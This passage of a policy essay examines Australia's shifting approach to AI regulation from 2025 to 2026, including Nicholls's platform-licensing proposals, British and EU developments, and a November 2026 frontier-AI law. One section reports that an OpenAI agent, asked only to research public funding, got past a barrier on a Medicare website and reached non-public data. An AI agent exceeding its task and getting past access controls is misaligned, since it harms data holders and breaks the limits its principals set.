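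Moving abroad also helps a company avoid copyright law more than it helps it avoid consumer law. Australian copyright law applies to copying done in Australia, so a developer can avoid it by training a model abroad. A retailer that moved its AI work to Singapore would still have to obey Australian consumer law because it would still be advertising to Australians. The guardrails could have worked like consumer law if Parliament had applied them to any system offered to Australians. Companies would then have had little reason to move unless they thought Australia could not enforce its law abroad.

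### Britain and the EU since 2025

Nicholls was right that there was no international norm to copy. The Productivity Commission found in December 2025 that countries with broad AI laws made up about 35 per cent of the OECD economy, while countries that had passed none made up 49 per cent. Canada, whose draft law had been one of the department's models, let it lapse before the 2025 election.

Britain has not produced the middle course Nicholls had in mind. The King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In September a government spokesperson said that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since told Parliament that he wants international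 agreement on AI safeguards before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that there is no timetable for a bill.

Britain therefore still relies mainly on existing laws and regulators, much as Nicholls recommended for Australia, and two parliamentary committees have found this inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and said that developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models. The government has moved towards filling that gap. Smith's *Britain is quietly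 seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

The EU has partly accepted the criticism that its Act was too complex. In June 2026 it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products to August 2028. It also created a way to limit the Act where a product law already has similar requirements, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This supports Nicholls's warning against copying the Act, at least on its original timetable.

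But the EU has kept the Act, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the changes as a general pause. The Council of the EU added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. It also gave providers less time to make AI-generated content identifiable, setting a new deadline of 2 December 2026. The supplier of the skincare company's image tool would have to meet that requirement in Europe, but Australian consumer law has no equivalent.

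## The guardrails are dropped and Nicholls proposes licensing, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the industry department, replaced the voluntary standard with Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices, such as deciding who is accountable and keeping people in control. The guidance is also voluntary. On 2 December the government released its National AI Plan, which left out the proposed mandatory guardrails.

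### The National AI Plan

The government's main reason was that it could act faster and more precisely through existing laws. In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the government promised to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed" and to give businesses certainty. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, later explained the lack of a single AI regulator by saying that AI would be part of "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). That is a good reason to leave hiring discrimination to the regulator that understands discrimination, but a weaker reason to have no regulator for the developers, whose models all the other regulators would have to deal with.

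The government did set up an AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* describes its role as evaluating new capabilities and sharing information about risks. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* points out that the institute is neither a regulator nor a statutory body. The institute could presumably find that a hiring model is biased, but could not order the developer to fix it.

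Some academics welcomed the change. In comments for Scimex, Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia said it was almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without catching ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie University thought looking for gaps in existing law first would avoid overlapping rules. Chahl's objection is serious for a law that regulates AI itself, but it matters less for a duty attached to a decision, such as automatically rejecting a job applicant, because the duty could apply whatever software the employer used.

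The critics doubted that existing laws could regulate AI adequately. In the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), Rebecca Johnson likened the approach to using road rules to regulate drones, because AI agents can now move money and deal with other systems without checking with the user. Timothy Koskie, who works at the same research centre as Nicholls, told Scimex that existing laws had already failed to protect Australian news media from digital platforms. In February 2026 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the National Press Club that Australia was failing to put safeguards in place, according to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026).

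Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, added that courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. Businesses therefore had less certainty than the government suggested. Bello y Villarino and Fraser also noted that the government abandoned the guardrails around the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, and asked whether Australian policy would change again with the next American president. The Productivity Commission had urged a pause for domestic reasons, so the timing does not prove that American pressure was the cause.

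The Centre for Future Work made the most damaging criticism because it judged the plan by the plan's own method. The plan relied on a review of workplace law and a parliamentary inquiry into employment standards to deal with AI at work, but neither had terms of reference that mentioned AI. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool would have had to rely on one of them considering AI anyway.

### A licence for digital platforms

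On 4 February 2026, two months after the plan, Nicholls (2026) published *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology*, a report on digital platforms, through the University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance. Australia requires banks, telecommunications companies, broadcasters, health providers and builders to hold licences or register, and Nicholls saw no good reason to exempt platforms. He wanted access to the Australian market to be "a privilege contingent upon demonstrable commitment to user safety and legal compliance".

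Nicholls thought enforcement after the event was failing because regulators often had to argue first about whom they could sue. A platform may reply that the conduct took place overseas, or that its Australian company does not control the algorithm. The courts then spend time and public money testing those claims before they consider the harm.

One of his examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through a quiz app. He dates the harm to 2015 and the settlement between Meta and the Australian Information Commissioner to 2024. Only part of those nine years went to arguing over jurisdiction. The commissioner sued in March 2020, and Facebook's American company disputed until March 2023 whether an Australian court could hear the case against it. A licence could have prevented most of that dispute, but the misuse would have come to light earlier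 only if the licence had required Facebook to report it. The consumer regulator won another of his examples, its case against the games company Valve, so existing law can reach foreign companies, though slowly.

Nicholls's licence would cover every associated company that controls, influences or benefits from the platform. A licence that bound only an Australian subsidiary would achieve little, because the subsidiary might only sell advertising while a foreign affiliate designs the product. The law would make one principal entity liable for the conduct of the others and apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia. If engineers in California changed an algorithm in a way that harmed Australian teenagers, the regulator could act against the principal entity without first working out which company employed the engineers.

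The federal Parliament can make laws only on subjects the Constitution gives it, and Nicholls relied mainly on three. The telecommunications power covers communications services, the corporations power covers foreign companies and Australian trading companies, and the trade and commerce power covers business across national and state borders. Where relevant, he added the external affairs power, which supports laws that carry out treaties or concern matters outside Australia. The corporations power would probably support a licence for foreign AI developers even if a court doubted that a language model was a communications service.

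Besides an address in Australia, the licence conditions Nicholls proposed included risk assessment, adequate resources, reporting, human review, redress for users and continuing fitness to hold a licence. He used financial services and broadcasting as precedents. A regulator could respond to breaches in stages, up to cancelling the licence. Several of these conditions resemble the guardrails on risk management, human oversight and complaints, so Nicholls now wanted platforms to have duties similar to those the government had just decided not to impose on AI.

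The report's summary has one sentence on AI, which calls the issue "also critical" for AI deployment but does not specify which AI companies would need a licence. Nicholls gave a narrower definition later in 2026, in an interview with the legal podcast *Ruminants*. He proposed licensing companies that meet both the Telecommunications Act's definition of a content service provider and the Online Safety Act's definition of a social media service. A company that only sold a language model to employers would not need a licence under this proposal.

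### Registration and infrastructure law

Feedback on the February report suggested that licensing would win more support if a simpler step came first, so Nicholls (2026) proposed registration in *Supplementary Report*, with three aims. If a foreign company sold a CV-ranking tool to an Australian employer, for example, registration would give rejected applicants an entity in Australia that they could sue. The law would link that entity to the tool, so it could not say that its parent had supplied it. The entity would also have to show that it could pay for the consequences of legal action. Otherwise, a foreign group could register a company with only a few dollars in the bank.

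Nicholls considered it essential that registration achieve the same outcomes as licensing. It could meet these three aims, but the February report had also proposed supervision, conditions and the threat of losing the licence. Registration alone would make a company easier to sue but would not require it to test its software. In the *Ruminants* interview he described an option between the two, a perpetual licence that might cost a dollar and would require a local entity responsible for everything the group supplied in Australia.

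The government had rejected licensing in April 2026, in its response to a review of the Online Safety Act, although it accepted a duty of care for platforms. Nicholls told *Ruminants* that the government was worried about Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. He thought this far too cautious, because the licence would apply equally to TikTok's Chinese owner and to any successful Australian platform. That is a good answer to the charge of singling out American companies, but the agreement also limits a government's power to make foreign service suppliers set up a local office. Treating every country alike would not solve that problem, which might also affect registration.

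Nicholls (2026) wrote about AI more directly in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*. The Act imposes security duties on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks. Nicholls argued that it does not explicitly cover AI services, even though Australian healthcare and finance depend on services hosted in the United States for some decisions. He found a similar gap for content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users. An outage at one of these networks, Akamai, disabled three of the four major banks for four hours in June 2021. A hospital that used an overseas AI model to decide which scans were urgent could be just as exposed to an outage.

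### What changed after February 2025

In his February 2025 article, Nicholls told marketers that existing law was a solid foundation and that excessive regulation could drive AI work offshore. A year later he criticised Australia for relying on "reactive, retrospective enforcement through general competition and consumer law". He had also advised against copying foreign laws, but now cited those of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea as evidence that platform licensing was feasible and necessary. The comparison is loose, because some of these laws don't license platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, only makes foreign providers appoint a legal representative, a requirement closer to his registration scheme.

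In 2025 Nicholls warned about regulation's effect on innovation, but in 2026 he noted that some of the world's most innovative economies had adopted platform rules. He now treated the cost of good behaviour as an ordinary business expense.

He still had confidence in the content of existing law. He told *Ruminants* that Australians harmed by addictive social media apps would have a good chance of winning under consumer law, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software as a product. He trusted the courts to decide such cases on their merits, as long as there was a company to sue. Much of the purpose of licensing, then, was to let people sue foreign companies under the laws he had recommended to marketers in 2025.

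The difference in subject explains most of the change. An Australian advertiser is easy to find, while a global platform can spend years disputing whether it is the right defendant. Nicholls had already made this point about X in September 2024, five months before the marketing article. His interest in rules that apply in advance also predates 2026. In 2025 Brown, Marsden and Nicholls published *Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets*, on how such rules could increase competition among the largest platforms, including those in AI.

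But the two subjects overlap, because the advertiser may well use an image tool whose foreign developer is much harder to pursue. The 2025 article's advice to businesses was sound, but it did not solve this problem.

Nicholls wrote the 2025 article as an ADMA manager and the 2026 reports for a university centre that studies AI governance, which may explain some of the difference in emphasis. His work for ADMA and the university overlapped, however. The University of Sydney introduced him as a member of its Discipline of Media and Communications in September 2024, when he already worked for ADMA. During that period he wrote about weak enforcement for the university and about the burden of regulation for a marketing publication, which suggests that he chose his emphasis partly to suit his readers.

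### The Medicare breach and the November 2026 proposal

The government's attitude to AI risk began to change before the public knew about the breach. In July 2026 Charlton warned that powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended", according to Weatherall's *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). That week the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his own department. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the government also promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. The new office would coordinate their design, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Weatherall, who co-directs Nicholls's centre, said in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026) that there was still little detail about the standards.

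A few days later, ministers set out five safety priorities, including a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to build safety into their products, according to MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026). In February, Nicholls had argued in a discussion of platforms that such a duty remains abstract until a regulator can monitor compliance and punish breaches, and that licence conditions would allow this.

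The breach had already happened on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent got past a barrier on a Medicare website and reached non-public information. Staff had only asked it to research public medicine funding on the internet. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a public address, according to The Queenslander's *Experts urge regulation as AI hack sounds alarm* (2026). Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre wanted reporting rules like those for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

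On 10 November Albanese announced a law and a new regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that he had also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was that the government consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. The review also raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about safety frameworks among the proposed duties. The table compares the proposal with the 2024 guardrails.

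| | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Incident reports | From deployers to developers | From companies to the government |
| Checks on models | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation |
| Regulator | Existing regulators or an AI regulator, depending on the option | A new AI safety regulator |
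| Status | Left out of the National AI Plan in December 2025 | Announced but not yet law |

Of the three options in 2024, the proposal is closest to the whole-of-economy Act, which the Australian Academy of Science had supported for consistency. Both would bind developers directly, but the new law would cover far fewer companies. An employer using a CV-ranking tool would have no new duties, nor would the tool's supplier unless it also developed frontier models. This is compatible with Charlton's argument for leaving everyday uses of AI to existing regulators, but it does not address the gap in discrimination law.

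From 10 December 2026, amendments passed in 2024 will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. A job applicant could learn from the policy that an employer uses ranking software, but would still have no general right to ask a person to reconsider the result.

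The frontier proposal has little detail so far. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation early in 2027 and notes that the government has not specified the civil penalties. Stark (2026), in *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, also found little about how the government would carry out its plans.

In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora of Monash University welcomed the move to binding rules but said reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened. He wanted companies to document what each agent may do unsupervised and to make agents stop when a system denies them access. His criticism fits the Medicare case, where faster reporting would have shortened the three-month delay but would not have kept the agent out. The proposed security controls might keep such an agent out if the law defines them to include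 limits on what agents may do. Geoff Webb, also of Monash, wanted the law to make developers and deployers clearly responsible for what their systems do.

Nicholls's 2026 reports point to a weakness in the proposal, though he was not among the experts in either article. The agent was working for OpenAI's staff, not for an Australian customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reported that the standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. A foreign developer with no business there could cause a similar breach without being covered by the standards, whereas Nicholls's licensing law would extend to conduct abroad that has results in Australia. The duties announced in November also did not require companies to have a local entity with the money to pay a penalty. Unless Parliament adds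 that requirement, the new regulator could face a jurisdictional dispute like the one that held up the Cambridge Analytica case.
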